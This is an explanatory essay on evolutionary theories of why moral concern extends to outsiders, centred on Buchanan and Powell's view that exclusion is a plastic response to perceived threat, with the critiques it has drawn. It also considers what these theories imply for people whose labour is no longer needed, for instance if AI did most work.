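# Does inclusive morality depend on low threat from outsiders? Evolutionary theories, their evidence, and people whose labor is no longer needed

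## What it means for moral concern to depend on safety

Moral concern is regard for others for their own sake. Full moral concern once went mainly to wealthy men of the dominant ethnic group. Since then, many societies have abolished slavery, given women equal legal rights, extended basic protections to foreigners and set aside public money for people with severe disabilities. In *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer (2019) describes a growing recognition that sex, race, wealth, religion, nationality and health are arbitrary grounds for deciding that someone matters less. He adds that this process has often been imperfect and in many places has not happened at all.

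The usual evolutionary explanations of altruism do not obviously predict concern for a stranger who is unrelated, cannot repay and belongs to another group. Biologists appeal mainly to three processes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* reviews. In kin selection, a gene that leads its bearer to help relatives spreads because the relatives carry copies of it. Reciprocity favors helping when the recipient is likely to return the favor, or when bystanders reward a reputation for generosity. In group selection, groups with many helpers outlast groups with few.

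In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell call the mismatch the "inclusivist anomaly". Their examples include laws against cruelty to animals, wide endorsement of racial equality as a principle (though prejudice persists), human rights, and the belief that people who can neither contribute nor retaliate still have claims on others. Governments enforce these commitments at considerable expense, often without benefiting the voters who support them. A Stone Age band with the same scruples would have lost meat and hides by respecting animals, and respecting every stranger would have left it vulnerable to neighbors who had no such respect.

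### Terms

People with an inclusive morality grant moral standing to those outside their own group, whether or not those outsiders can help or harm them. For example, a paramedic might treat an unconscious stranger without asking where she comes from. People with an exclusivist morality reserve full concern for their own group and treat outsiders with distrust, hostility or disregard. Villagers with this morality might search all night for a neighbor's lost child but not for the child of travelers camped nearby. Both moralities come in degrees, and the same person can be inclusive about race and exclusivist about nationality.

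The moral circle is the set of beings that a person or society treats as mattering for their own sake. Someone who pays a vet to treat the dog and puts down poison for the rats includes the dog in their moral circle but not the rats. Graham and colleagues (2017) suggest that most people feel pulled both to care more for those close to them and to extend concern as widely as possible, and that they resolve this conflict in very different ways. An outgroup is a set of people whom someone sees as belonging to a group other than their own. To a supporter of the German football club Borussia Dortmund, fans of nearby Schalke are an outgroup on match day, though some of them may be colleagues at work.

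The ancestral environment means the conditions in which human psychology evolved, mainly life in small foraging bands during the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended more than 10,000 years ago. The craving for sugar and fat that helped people in that environment can harm them now that both are easy to get.

Adaptive plasticity is an evolved capacity to develop different traits in response to cues from the environment. Buchanan and Powell note that some plants grow tall in a crowded forest and wide in an open field. This is a developmental response, because the plant keeps the shape it grows into. Facultative responses, such as a suntan, can come and go throughout life. Plasticity matters to the argument because it means that an evolved trait, even an innate one, can vary greatly with circumstances.

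### Favoritism, disregard and hostility

People often use the word "prejudice" for favoring one's own group, disregarding outsiders, and being hostile to them, but these are different attitudes. A manager who tells her cousin about a job before anyone else hears of it is favoring her own. If she never considers who else might need the work, she is also disregarding outsiders. If she writes a false reference to keep one of them unemployed, she is being hostile.

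Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, separate them with a simple formula for what a person values:

u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ

Here x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is a fellow group member's and xₒ is an outsider's. The weights α and γ express how much she cares about the group member's payoff and the outsider's, respectively. If α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, she will give up a dollar whenever an outsider gains more than five dollars from it. If γ = 0, she will give up nothing, however much an outsider would gain. If γ = −0.2, she will pay a dollar to make an outsider lose more than five. She favors her own group in all three cases, because γ is less than α. So we can't tell from people's preference for their own group whether they would help an outsider, ignore him or hurt him.

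The sociologist William Graham Sumner thought in 1906 that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders grow together. The psychologist Gordon Allport disagreed in 1954, and most of the evidence collected in Marilynn Brewer's *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) favors Allport. In Brewer's earlier fieldwork with Donald Campbell on 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, nearly every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and friendliness. Yet across the groups, how highly people thought of their own group had almost no correlation with how much distance they kept from outsiders. In laboratory studies, people in arbitrary groups give more money to their own side, but the bias nearly disappears when they have to hand out losses.

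Everyday discrimination seems to follow the same pattern. The psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Thomas Pettigrew propose that most discrimination in the United States comes from people favoring others like themselves (University of Washington, *Favoritism, not hostility, causes most discrimination, says UW psychology professor*, 2014). In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015), Weisel and Böhm had football fans and supporters of political parties play games for money. They found that players were generally reluctant to harm the other side, except when the groups were divided over morality. Greater enmity made players treat the other side worse, but only by refusing to help it.

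Games among people who live under police and courts are weak evidence about armed groups. But Böhm and colleagues also worked with the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia where most people have experienced violent conflict directly, for instance through the death or injury of a relative. When participants were asked to divide money between a fellow Nyangatom and a member of a specific enemy group, the researchers classed 100 of 111 as weakly rather than strongly parochial.

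Brewer argues that perceived threat ties love of one's own group to hatred of others. She cites a 1998 study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing. Those who identified more strongly with their own group thought worse of Afrikaners, with whom they saw themselves in conflict, but no worse of English-speaking whites.

Disregard can still do harm. A neighbor's indifference can kill someone who depends on that neighbor for food, though it does little harm to a person who can feed herself. Brewer also warns that there is a fine line between an absence of trust and active distrust.

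### How conflict could have favored altruism

In the standard selectionist account of morality, as Buchanan and Powell reconstruct it, human ancestors began hunting large, dangerous animals with spears some 400,000 years ago, which took several people. A hunter who kept the whole carcass would find nobody willing to join the next hunt, so bands that enforced fair shares did better. But anyone who confronts a cheat takes a risk for everyone else's benefit, so selection within the band should eliminate such people. Selection between bands can preserve them, but many theorists think it is strong enough only where bands often fight and destroy one another. These theorists infer that deadly conflict between bands helped produce cooperation within them.

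Parochial altruism combines self-sacrifice for fellow group members with hostility to outsiders. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann 2016) traces the idea to Darwin. The best-known model of it is in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, by the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007). They simulated 20 groups of 26 members in each generation. Each member is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant, which makes four types. An altruist gives up 0.01 units to produce 0.02 units that the whole group shares, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet in peace, a tolerant member gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026 in all, while a parochial member gains nothing. Altruism and parochialism are therefore both disadvantages within a group, where tolerant non-altruists do best.

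Meetings between groups turn hostile more often when either side has more parochial members. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, the only type that fights. If they make up 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, the probability of war is 20 percent. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' offspring replace them. An individual parochial altruist would still expect more descendants by switching to another type, but parochial altruists spread because the groups they defeat tend to contain fewer of them.

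Over many thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile; in the peaceful state, the figures were 4 percent and 24 percent. A switch from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Most people in the peaceful state were tolerant non-altruists, who deal with outsiders for gain and make sacrifices for nobody, so even that state did not show inclusive morality. Tolerant altruists, the only one of the four types who would bear a cost for both insiders and outsiders, were rare in both states.

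It is unclear how closely the model matches real history. Its warlike state requires war to kill 3.6 percent of the population in each generation, less than a third of Bowles's estimate from archaeological and ethnographic records. But there is little direct evidence of war from the period when morality probably emerged. Buchanan and Powell point out that archaeologists have found no skeletons from that time with spear points lodged in them. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly dates true warfare to the rise of farming. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks cooperation came first and made war possible, and *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions shared child-rearing and foraging as rival explanations of human cooperation. Choi and Bowles concede that nobody has found genes of the kind they assume, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override parochialism.

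Böhm and colleagues say most scholars now find the genetic reading of the 2007 model implausible. They tested a cultural reading, in which conflict reshapes people's preferences within a lifetime or a few generations. The results were mixed. Nyangatom living near a violent border were more generous to their own people than those living several days' walk inland, but no more parochial toward the enemy. Nearly everyone was already parochial toward that enemy, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Americans favored their own side slightly more in whichever division they saw as most bitter (a difference of 0.14 standard deviations), but were no more generous to it. Neither comparison can establish cause. Still, a person's parochialism varied with the outgroup, which the 2007 model doesn't allow because it treats parochialism as a fixed trait.

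### When one group no longer needs another

If morality began as a set of rules among people who needed one another, it may still depend on that need. Buchanan and Powell call this the strategic conception of morality, in which only those who can contribute to cooperation or disrupt it have moral standing. They reject it as an account of what morality is now. Taken as a prediction, it implies that a group can lose standing either by looking dangerous, which attracts hostility, or by being of no use and too weak to cause trouble, in which case others ignore it.

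An economically superfluous population is one whose labor those in power no longer need for production, administration or defense. Ordinary unemployment is milder, since employers expect to hire again and the state may still want soldiers. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that neglecting the poor is imprudent because technology increasingly enables them to retaliate violently. Buchanan and Powell reply that the harm from neglect falls mostly on the neglected, and that rich societies lose little by it. If Buchanan and Powell are right, there is already some concern for people who can neither help nor hurt rich societies, but the current world order does little for them.

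If inclusion depends on certain conditions, what are they, and would they still hold if one group no longer needed another, as might happen if AI did most of the work? There are four main answers.

One view is that evolved human nature sets tight limits on how far moral concern can widen. Buchanan and Powell call this evoconservatism and find versions of it in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who suspects that love within groups may be the most humans can manage, and in Stephen Asma and Francis Fukuyama. The claim can mean that inclusive morality is merely an aspiration, that it will not last, that it has already gone as far as it can, or only that it will meet resistance. Buchanan and Powell accept the claim about resistance, with qualifications. They object that the reasoning behind the stronger claims would also imply that people cannot give many human beings any moral consideration at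 all, yet plenty of people do. On the evoconservative view, concern for people whose labor is no longer needed was always shallow and would be among the first things to disappear.

Buchanan and Powell first proposed in *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016) that exclusivist morality is a plastic response to signs of outgroup threat. If they are right, moral concern for people whose labor is no longer needed would depend more on how dangerous they seem than on how useful they are.

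A third answer is that moral concern depends on exchange. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* traces friendly relations between groups to trade, intermarriage, shared information and common defense, all cases in which outsiders have something to offer. The key condition is complementarity, in which one group supplies what another needs and cannot easily replace. Abundance alone may not sustain these relations. *The evolution of intergroup cooperation* cites a model of early humans in which sharing food between groups aids survival when resources are moderately plentiful. Sharing takes too much from the giver when food is scarce and brings little benefit when food is abundant. If exchange is what sustains concern, people whose labor is no longer needed could lose it even in a peaceful and rich world.

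Sauer thinks institutions with well-designed rules can secure decent treatment for strangers without requiring anyone to feel much for them, so the limits of sympathy need not determine how strangers are treated. If he is right, people whose labor is no longer needed would keep their standing for as long as those institutions lasted, which would depend largely on whether the people running them still had reasons to maintain them.

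## The theory that exclusion is an evolved response to signs of threat

Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusivist morality develops where people detect signs of outgroup threat, and that a more inclusive morality can develop where those signs are weak or absent. They see this as similar to how some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if the water they develop in carries chemical traces of predators. This armor slows the flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water does better without it.

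In this theory, people respond to signs that accompanied four dangers in the ancestral environment. Strangers might attack a band, exploit it, compete with it for resources, or infect it with diseases to which it had no immunity. Buchanan and Powell also describe a danger from "social parasites", newcomers who weaken a group by taking a share without contributing or by ignoring its norms.

The flea has to detect predators for itself, but people also learn about outsiders from each other. A child who hears that the people across the river poison wells can be wary of them without first being poisoned. Learning from others is safer than trial and error, but it spreads false warnings as well as true ones.

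### Why selection might favor a conditional response

A band that drives off every stranger loses trade, marriage partners and allies, and is more likely to end up in fights that hurt both sides. If outsiders had always been dangerous, selection would have favored permanent hostility despite these losses. Buchanan and Powell think conditions varied. Hunter-gatherers commonly marry outside their group and form military alliances, and research on Pleistocene technology suggests that long-distance trade is older than language. If so, bands that could be hostile or friendly as the situation required would have done better than bands that could only be hostile.

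Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that half of all bands live beside raiders and half beside willing traders. A hostile band raises 8 children beside raiders and 5 beside traders. A friendly band raises 2 beside raiders and 10 beside traders. Bands that are always hostile then average 6.5 children, and bands that are always friendly average 6. Bands that act on their judgment of their neighbors average 7.9 if they judge correctly four times out of five. If they are right only half the time, they average 6.25 and would do better to stay hostile. So the argument holds only if conditions varied and the signs of danger were fairly reliable.

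Nobody can observe the ancestral environment, so Buchanan and Powell also look at our closest relatives. Chimpanzees depend on scarce, scattered food, and their groups raid and kill one another. Bonobos have plentiful food that stays in one place, and their groups are relatively peaceful. Humans are equally related to both, but bonobos have small teeth, short faces and other traits also found in domesticated animals, which suggests that selection made them tamer after they split from chimpanzees. Buchanan and Powell therefore infer that early humans were probably more like chimpanzees. The comparison supports the idea that scarcity leads to conflict between groups, but it is poor evidence for plasticity, because it shows two species evolving apart, while the theory is about one species responding differently to different surroundings.

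Buchanan and Powell also consider another possible history, in which indiscriminate helping came first and exclusion was a later, cultural addition. Perhaps the earliest humans lived in tiny families and helped anyone they met, because anyone they met was probably a relative. As groups grew and met more often, cultures that drew a sharp line between "us" and "them" would have outlasted the rest. Buchanan and Powell think the evidence favors their main account, but they point out that either history would leave people able to include or exclude outsiders. This plasticity is enough for their case against evoconservatism, whether or not it is itself an adaptation.

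They often call the mechanism a "toggle", but they warn against taking the word literally. People are more or less inclusive, and they can be inclusive in one respect and exclusive in another. The mechanism is therefore more like a plant that adjusts its growth to the angle of the sun than a flea that either has armor or does not. On this view, each additional sign of threat makes exclusion somewhat more likely, and there is no level of danger at which people jump from inclusive to exclusive.

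### Inclusion as a luxury

Buchanan and Powell derive three hypotheses from this model:

1. Inclusive morality is a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of the ancestral environment.
2. Gains in inclusion can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people come to believe that they have returned.
3. Ordinary mental biases and bad sources of information can create that belief when it is false, especially if powerful people have an interest in spreading it.

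They support the first hypothesis mainly with history. Large-scale movements against slavery and cruelty to animals arose only after the great gains in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. They add that xenophobia tends to rise in severe economic downturns, that people in war zones and failed states cling to their own group and distrust others, and that deadly disease outbreaks lead even distant countries to treat foreigners harshly.

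The timing of abolition fits the hypothesis, but it also fits others. Literacy, cheap printing, markets and governments that responded to public opinion were all growing in Britain in the same period, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much safety and wealth contributed. Buchanan and Powell do not claim that we can. They think insecurity makes people more inclined to exclude others, and that exclusion then makes everyone less secure.

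Under the second hypothesis, believing there is a threat matters as much as actually facing one. Buchanan and Powell argue that leaders can exploit this by starting a conflict that wrecks the institutions of peaceful exchange, which makes the danger real, or by persuading people of a danger that does not exist. An imagined danger can also become real. If people wrongly believe that a neighboring group is hostile and prepare to defend themselves, the neighbors may expect an attack and prepare as well, which seems to confirm the original fear.

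Their main example is the belief, influential in Germany, Italy and Japan before the Second World War, that nations must dominate or be destroyed. Leaders who held this belief broke up existing international cooperation and so helped create the violent world they had described. The Allies then found it hard to keep to their own principles and bombed German and Japanese civilians.

The outsiders can be members of the same society. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, supporters of eugenics described people with supposedly bad genes as a source of infection. They also called such people "useless eaters" and calculated how much wealth generations of them would consume, and some predicted a return to primitive scarcity. So on this theory, people who cannot contribute can face hostility if someone persuades the public that they are a danger to everyone else.

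### The cost of missing an enemy

Buchanan and Powell argue that wrongly trusting strangers was far more dangerous in the ancestral environment than wrongly distrusting them. A band that mistook raiders for traders could lose lives, whereas the opposite mistake lost it only an opportunity to trade.

Suppose that one stranger in 20 is dangerous, that trusting a dangerous stranger costs 100 units and that turning away a harmless one costs 2. A band that trusts everybody loses an average of 5 units per stranger (5 percent of 100). A band that distrusts everybody loses only 1.9 (95 percent of 2). Distrust is the better policy even though it is mistaken 19 times out of 20. In general, it pays to distrust a stranger whenever

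p > F / (E + F)

where p is the probability that the stranger is dangerous, E is the cost of missing an enemy and F is the cost of missing a friend. In the example, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2 percent.

Buchanan and Powell use this reasoning to explain a pattern in how people judge outsiders. The psychologist Lawrence Hirschfeld found that young children tend to sort people into groups and assume that all members of a group share a hidden essence. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie adds that when one member of a group does something violent, people readily conclude that the others would do the same, but they don't generalize this way from good deeds. If people were merely sorting humans into kinds as they sort animals, they would generalize from both. A tendency to generalize from bad deeds but not good ones makes sense if its function was to avoid harmful mistakes.

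Modern institutions change the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose that police and hospitals reduce the loss from trusting an enemy to 10 units, while markets raise the loss from distrusting a friend to 5. The threshold for distrust rises to a one-in-three chance that a stranger is an enemy, and trusting everyone leads to a much smaller average loss than distrusting everyone (0.5 units per stranger against 4.75). People whose instincts evolved under the old conditions may still be too suspicious.

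The formula also implies that the less useful a group is, the less danger it takes to make distrust worthwhile, so usefulness matters even in a theory about threat. If turning away a person with nothing to offer loses only 0.1 units, and missing an enemy still loses 10, distrust is worthwhile once about one in a hundred such people is dangerous. All these numbers are invented, and the argument predicts only the direction of the bias.

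### What safety leaves open

Buchanan and Powell say repeatedly that safety allows inclusive morality but does not guarantee it. They expect that prehistoric bands at peace with their neighbors dealt with them mostly out of self-interest rather than concern. They also think favoritism toward one's own group is older than hostility to others and varies less with culture and circumstances. They write that where people do not meet in developed markets, strangers may see one another as people to be feared at worst and "disregarded at best".

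In Böhm and colleagues' formula, γ is the weight on an outsider's payoff. Buchanan and Powell's mechanism explains how threat can push γ below zero. Removing the threat can bring it back to about zero, but people will make sacrifices for outsiders only if something else raises γ further.

Buchanan and Powell suggest several things that could make morality more inclusive. One is markets, which give people a reason to cooperate with strangers. For this they rely on bargaining experiments in which people from market societies divided money more fairly. They also mention technologies that connect distant groups, practices that help people see things from another's point of view, and better moral reasoning.

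The campaign against slavery in Britain shows how much work this can take. Abolitionists arranged speaking tours and publications in which freed slaves refuted the claim that Africans lacked reason. Antislavery societies sent artists onto slave ships under false pretenses to draw the conditions on board, and gave clergymen ready-made sermons. These efforts would have achieved little without a public that could read and a government that listened to it. The campaign for animal welfare is a clearer example of concern for those with no power to help or harm, because the animals could not take part in it.

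The theory therefore predicts that the standing of people whose labor is no longer needed would depend on whatever besides exchange sustains concern for strangers. It doesn't predict that others would hate them.

These concessions make the theory more plausible but also harder to test. If a safe society remains exclusive, some other ingredient may be missing, or an old culture may have outlived the conditions that produced it. Buchanan and Powell give the second explanation for the culture of honor in the American South, which they trace to Scotch-Irish herders from lawless country where a reputation for violence deterred thieves. If people become exclusive when there is no danger, they may have wrongly perceived a threat. Buchanan and Powell reply that philosophers no longer treat falsifiability as the gold standard, and that what matters is whether the theory helps explain moral progress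 and regression.

That answer is too easy, because a theory compatible with almost any result can seem to explain a great deal. A fairer test would measure how threatened people feel separately from how they treat outsiders. If people came to feel much more threatened by a group but treated it no worse, that would count strongly against the theory.

### Can adults change?

In *The Space Between*, the philosopher of biology Clarke (2019) points out that the water flea is a poor model for what Buchanan and Powell want to explain. The flea either grows armor or doesn't during a short period early in life, and it cannot change afterward. Clarke thinks Buchanan and Powell would do better to treat exclusivist morality as a facultative response, like a suntan.

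Buchanan and Powell's wording leaves unclear whether signs of threat affect people only during development or also in adulthood. *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* refers to signs of threat that people detect "during development", and their book often repeats this. But the book also says that groups could switch "within and across generations", and much of its evidence concerns adults.

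If exclusivist morality is a developmental response, a woman who grew up in a safe and prosperous town and is 40 when a war or an epidemic begins should stay about as inclusive as she was. Her young children might grow up to distrust outsiders, and they would still distrust them after the danger had passed. A society would therefore change slowly and recover just as slowly. If about 2 percent of the adult population is replaced each year, ten years of danger could change at most a fifth of it.

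If the response is facultative, the same woman could turn against her foreign neighbors within weeks, despite her safe childhood. Her hostility could fade when the danger ended, and the experience would not permanently change her children. People of all ages would react in roughly the same way to the same events.

The two could also combine, with childhood setting how easily a person becomes alarmed and later events determining how alarmed she is at any moment. This version could fit almost any result unless its supporters say in advance how much childhood should matter. Researchers could estimate childhood's effect by comparing adults who faced the same danger but grew up in different conditions.

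The second and third hypotheses need at least some facultative response. If threat affected people only while they were growing up, neither a recession nor a demagogue could make adults more xenophobic. Leaders can also target the young. Buchanan and Powell describe a teachers' manual in Nazi Germany that told schools to teach the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Still, a purely developmental theory would make adults' inclusive commitments much more secure than Buchanan and Powell think they are.

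The difference matters most for people who have always been safe, such as members of a rich and well-protected minority. Their concern for others should last through a sudden scare if the developmental reading is right, but they could lose it as quickly as anyone else if the facultative reading is right.

### Is the response evolved or learned?

Clarke also doubts that exclusivist morality has to be innate. Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that favoritism toward one's own ethnic group appears around age three, occurs across cultures and operates automatically. They admit that this does not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the favoritism is innate, but think it strongly suggests some genetic basis.

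Clarke replies that three years is a long time to learn. Close relatives do most of the caring for small children, often in segregated societies, so children may learn that people who look like them give them what they want. They also hear sermons, follow sports and watch how their parents treat others. Some innate behaviors, by contrast, appear within days or weeks of birth. Occurring across cultures doesn't show that exclusion is innate either, since cooking also occurs across cultures and is learned. Clarke argues that the evidence is compatible with both an innate and a cultural explanation, and that Buchanan and Powell choose the innate one because they prefer innate causes. She does not claim to have shown that exclusion is purely cultural.

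Much of their argument would survive if she were right. If people learn to exclude, they can presumably learn not to, and evoconservatism would be even weaker. But the four ancestral dangers would lose their special status. Buchanan and Powell expect even a society with strong cosmopolitan commitments to find it extremely hard to overcome fear of a group that seemed violent or disease-ridden. If the response is learned, a society might teach its children to stay calm about signs of violence or disease. It might equally teach them to despise people for something that posed no danger in the Pleistocene, such as being out of work.

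Clarke also suggests an alternative origin story that starts with the care of children rather than with hunting and war, the usual starting points, which were mostly men's work. Human infants are helpless for much longer than chimpanzee infants, yet hunter-gatherer mothers give birth every two or three years, nearly twice as often as chimpanzees. A mother with two or three dependent children needed help from grandmothers, siblings and others, some of them unrelated. On this account, care had already spread from mothers and babies to the wider group, and it took only a further push to extend it to strangers.

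Maternal care doesn't guarantee kindness to outsiders. It depends on whether the mother has enough to live on, and she can be ruthless toward anyone who seems to threaten her child. Clarke therefore accepts that her account leads to many of the same recommendations, such as letting people grow up feeling safe, supported and well provided for, though she would put more emphasis on good parenting. So the link between safety and moral concern doesn't depend on whether morality began in war.

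In *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?*, Sterelny agrees that human morality is plastic and that evoconservatism is wrong, but he gives a different evolutionary explanation for the plasticity. Clarke cites Sterelny's earlier argument that moral development can be reliable without genes that specify its content, because adults organize the surroundings in which children learn. If so, a child's morality may depend as much on what adults arrange for her to learn as on how dangerous her surroundings are, and two equally safe societies could raise children with very different morals.

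Sterelny also objects that Buchanan and Powell assume what they need to prove when they call greater inclusion progress, since some people think obligations arise only from particular relationships. This is a serious objection to their moral conclusions, but it does not affect their predictions about threat.

### Replies and later work

In *Reply to Comments*, Buchanan and Powell (2019) accept that some criticisms are "well taken" but maintain that none undermines the core of their theory. They have a good case on innateness, because their argument against evoconservatism needs only a flexible capacity, whatever its origin. To resolve the difficulty about the flea, however, they need to choose between the two readings, because these make different predictions about adults.

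Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly, who reviewed the book in 2019, think it gives too little weight to cultural evolution, the process by which norms, skills and institutions change as people pass them on. They argue that abolition took place in a setting that cultural evolution had been building for thousands of generations, even if it looks like a sudden response to favorable conditions. If they are right, a society that became safe would not quickly develop an inclusive morality unless it had the norms and institutions to build on. Brownstein and Kelly otherwise find the theory persuasive, though they are surprised that the book contains so little about climate change, which could make people less secure and make them feel even less secure than they are.

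The theory also requires an ancestral environment harsh enough to explain why exclusion is so common, yet varied enough to favor people who could be friendly, and these requirements are in tension. Lewens (2019), in *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, likewise finds tensions in how Buchanan and Powell use the concept of an ancestral environment. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, says that there was no single ancestral environment. The pressure toward tribalism differed between places and periods, and in some of them trade and marriage between groups rewarded flexibility. This makes the evolution of plasticity easier to understand, but it also makes "ancestral conditions" a less precise standard for judging the present.

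*Our Moral Fate* also explains why inclusion became possible so late. Humans became so good at altering their surroundings to suit their needs that they achieved what Buchanan calls surplus reproductive success. They could then take on moral commitments that did nothing for their survival or reproduction. A band on the edge of starvation might have died out if it fed strangers, but a rich country can pay for the care of severely disabled people without risking its survival.

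People who are able to be inclusive may still not want to be, and Buchanan names further conditions, including mass literacy and a culture in which people expect one another to give reasons. He also argues that groups within rich societies compete for power and wealth, and that through their ideologies they direct at fellow citizens the tribal responses that people once reserved for other societies. He thinks this may be destroying democracy. He hopes people will learn enough about their own moral psychology to create surroundings that bring out its inclusive side, whereas Sauer would rather rely on institutions that work around that psychology.

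## The view that evolved limits remain and institutions must do the work

Evoconservatives doubt that people would come to care much about outsiders even in very safe surroundings. Conservatives have argued for centuries that human nature limits what reformers can achieve, and evoconservatives think evolutionary science now supports them. As Buchanan and Powell and Sauer reconstruct it, the argument goes roughly like this:

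1. An inclusive society can last only if its members care about people beyond their own circle.
2. The capacity to care evolved through kin selection, reciprocity and competition between groups, none of which rewarded help for outsiders.
3. People have therefore inherited a strong tendency to divide the world into "us" and "them" and to keep most of their concern for "us".
4. Culture can do little to change this tendency.

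It follows that reforms which rely on concern for everyone will fail or will not last.

Asma argues that moral emotions evolved for communities of kith and kin and so "cannot stretch indefinitely" to strangers and animals. Haidt adds that love within a group is stronger when its members resemble one another, share a fate and limit free riding. Fukuyama concludes that political orders must rest on a view of human nature that takes these biases seriously. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner extend the argument to institutions, saying that if individuals feel little for distant foreigners, we should not expect the states they form to do better.

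Some conservatives think our evolved limits are good for us. Larry Arnhart would judge political regimes by how well they satisfy people's evolved desires. The New Atlantis' *Moderately Socially Conservative Darwinians* links this outlook to Aristotle's idea that people are most likely to be happy when they live according to their natural purposes.

Some experiments support the claim that sympathy is limited. Sauer cites work by Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues on "compassion fade", in which people feel most for a single identifiable person in need and much less as the number grows. Knowing that they cannot help everyone also makes people less likely to believe they can help anyone. But these findings concern numbers, and would apply equally to someone trying to help a thousand members of her own group. Sauer adds that the line between "us" and "them" can fall almost anywhere. A line between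 supporters of Manchester United and Liverpool, for example, might do little harm.

The evolutionary story doesn't have to lead to conservative conclusions either. The psychologist Joshua Greene accepts that morality evolved to make people cooperate within groups, and that this set groups against one another, but he thinks groups can still look for shared moral ground. Haidt may mean only that love is limited. His remark matters for politics only if people must love outsiders to treat them decently, and he does not directly address whether they must.

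### Concern for those who can neither help nor harm

Buchanan and Powell's main counterexample is the treatment of animals and severely disabled people. If moral concern could reach only those who can repay kindness or punish neglect, it would exclude both. Yet Buchanan and Powell point out that many countries spend a lot on the legal rights of people with intellectual disabilities, even under serious economic strain. Some countries have banned research on great apes, and others spend money to reduce the fear and pain of animals at slaughter. Legislators passed such laws despite opposition from people who stood to lose money.

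Kitcher suggests that domestication created a larger cooperative society that now includes animals. This is a very loose sense of cooperation, since farmers still profit from treating animals badly and the animals cannot do anything about it.

Another possibility is that modern media set off an old instinct by mistake. Our ancestors felt for the suffering people in front of them, who were usually members of their own band, and now a photograph can produce the same feeling for a stranger. Buchanan and Powell accept that this may play a part, but they don't think empathy is reliable enough to explain laws and budgets. In the Rwandan genocide, most victims were attacked at arm's length, many by their neighbors. Buchanan and Powell add that humans had the relevant instincts for tens of thousands of years before inclusive morality became common, so the instincts alone cannot explain why it did.

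They think any explanation must include "open-ended normativity", the capacity to reflect on moral rules and revise them, even when doing so reduces one's chances of survival or reproduction. They admit they lack a good account of when people use this capacity. It is also hard to establish how often moral reasoning, rather than interest or social pressure, has changed history.

The counterexample does refute the claim that inclusive morality is merely an aspiration. Buchanan and Powell also argue that no evolutionary theory shows that a practice must collapse because it goes against inherited tendencies. Anyone who thinks concern cannot extend beyond the nation has to explain how it came to cover millions of fellow citizens who will never meet.

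But the two examples are weaker evidence than they look. Disabled people have relatives who vote, and any voter could become disabled or have a disabled child, so kinship and self-interest may explain part of the spending. Animals have no such advocates, but most of the laws that protect them are cheap. For example, a farmer required to slaughter pigs less painfully can still sell the pork. The examples show that many people will accept modest costs for beings who offer nothing in return. Supporting a large population whose labor nobody needed could cost far more, and the people paying might have no relatives among those they supported.

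### If altruism is parochial at root

Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, accept that exclusion may be a plastic response to threat, but argue that Buchanan and Powell cannot infer from this that removing the threat makes people inclusive. If prehistoric people dealt with outsiders mainly out of self-interest, as Buchanan and Powell believe, then people who stop fearing outsiders become willing to trade with those who have something useful to offer, but need not care at all about those who don't.

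Buchanan and Powell admit this, but Persson and Savulescu think the problem is more fundamental, because Buchanan and Powell also describe altruism and exclusion as "two sides of the same adaptive coin" and warn that a drug that strengthened altruism might make people more hostile to outsiders. If altruism and exclusion are inseparable, making people safe could not produce full inclusion, because altruism would always stop at the edge of the group.

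Persson and Savulescu don't think altruism is inseparable from conflict between groups. Such conflict may have been necessary for altruism to evolve, but altruism could persist and spread after the conflict ended. In peacetime it could spread to trading partners, whose contributions everyone welcomes. People can also choose to vividly imagine another person's pain, and many who do so want to relieve it, unless they already see that person as hostile or disgusting.

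Trade would not extend concern to people with nothing to sell. Imagination could, but nobody has to use it, and people who would then have to pay for help have a reason not to. Persson and Savulescu doubt that most people's altruism is strong enough for problems such as global poverty. Their earlier *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* called for research into drugs, brain stimulation and genetic modification that might strengthen it, alongside cultural and social measures. Persson and Savulescu admit that morally imperfect people would have to develop these treatments and decide to take them, and say they have no satisfactory solution to this problem.

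Buchanan and Powell can answer that people may revise their rules because they see that they are arbitrary, without first feeling more sympathy for outsiders. Persson and Savulescu reply that people who began with a self-interested view of outsiders would merely extend that view to outsiders they no longer feared. The disagreement is therefore about whether reasoning can move people to make sacrifices for those they have little sympathy for.

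### Right where it matters most

Sauer argues that Buchanan and Powell have conceded too much. They call inclusive morality a luxury good, but the need for it is greatest where groups oppress or kill one another, and those places tend to be poor and unstable. By Buchanan and Powell's own account, people there are unlikely to become much more inclusive. Sauer concludes that the evoconservatives, who say that wider concern is psychologically unrealistic, are right "where it matters most".

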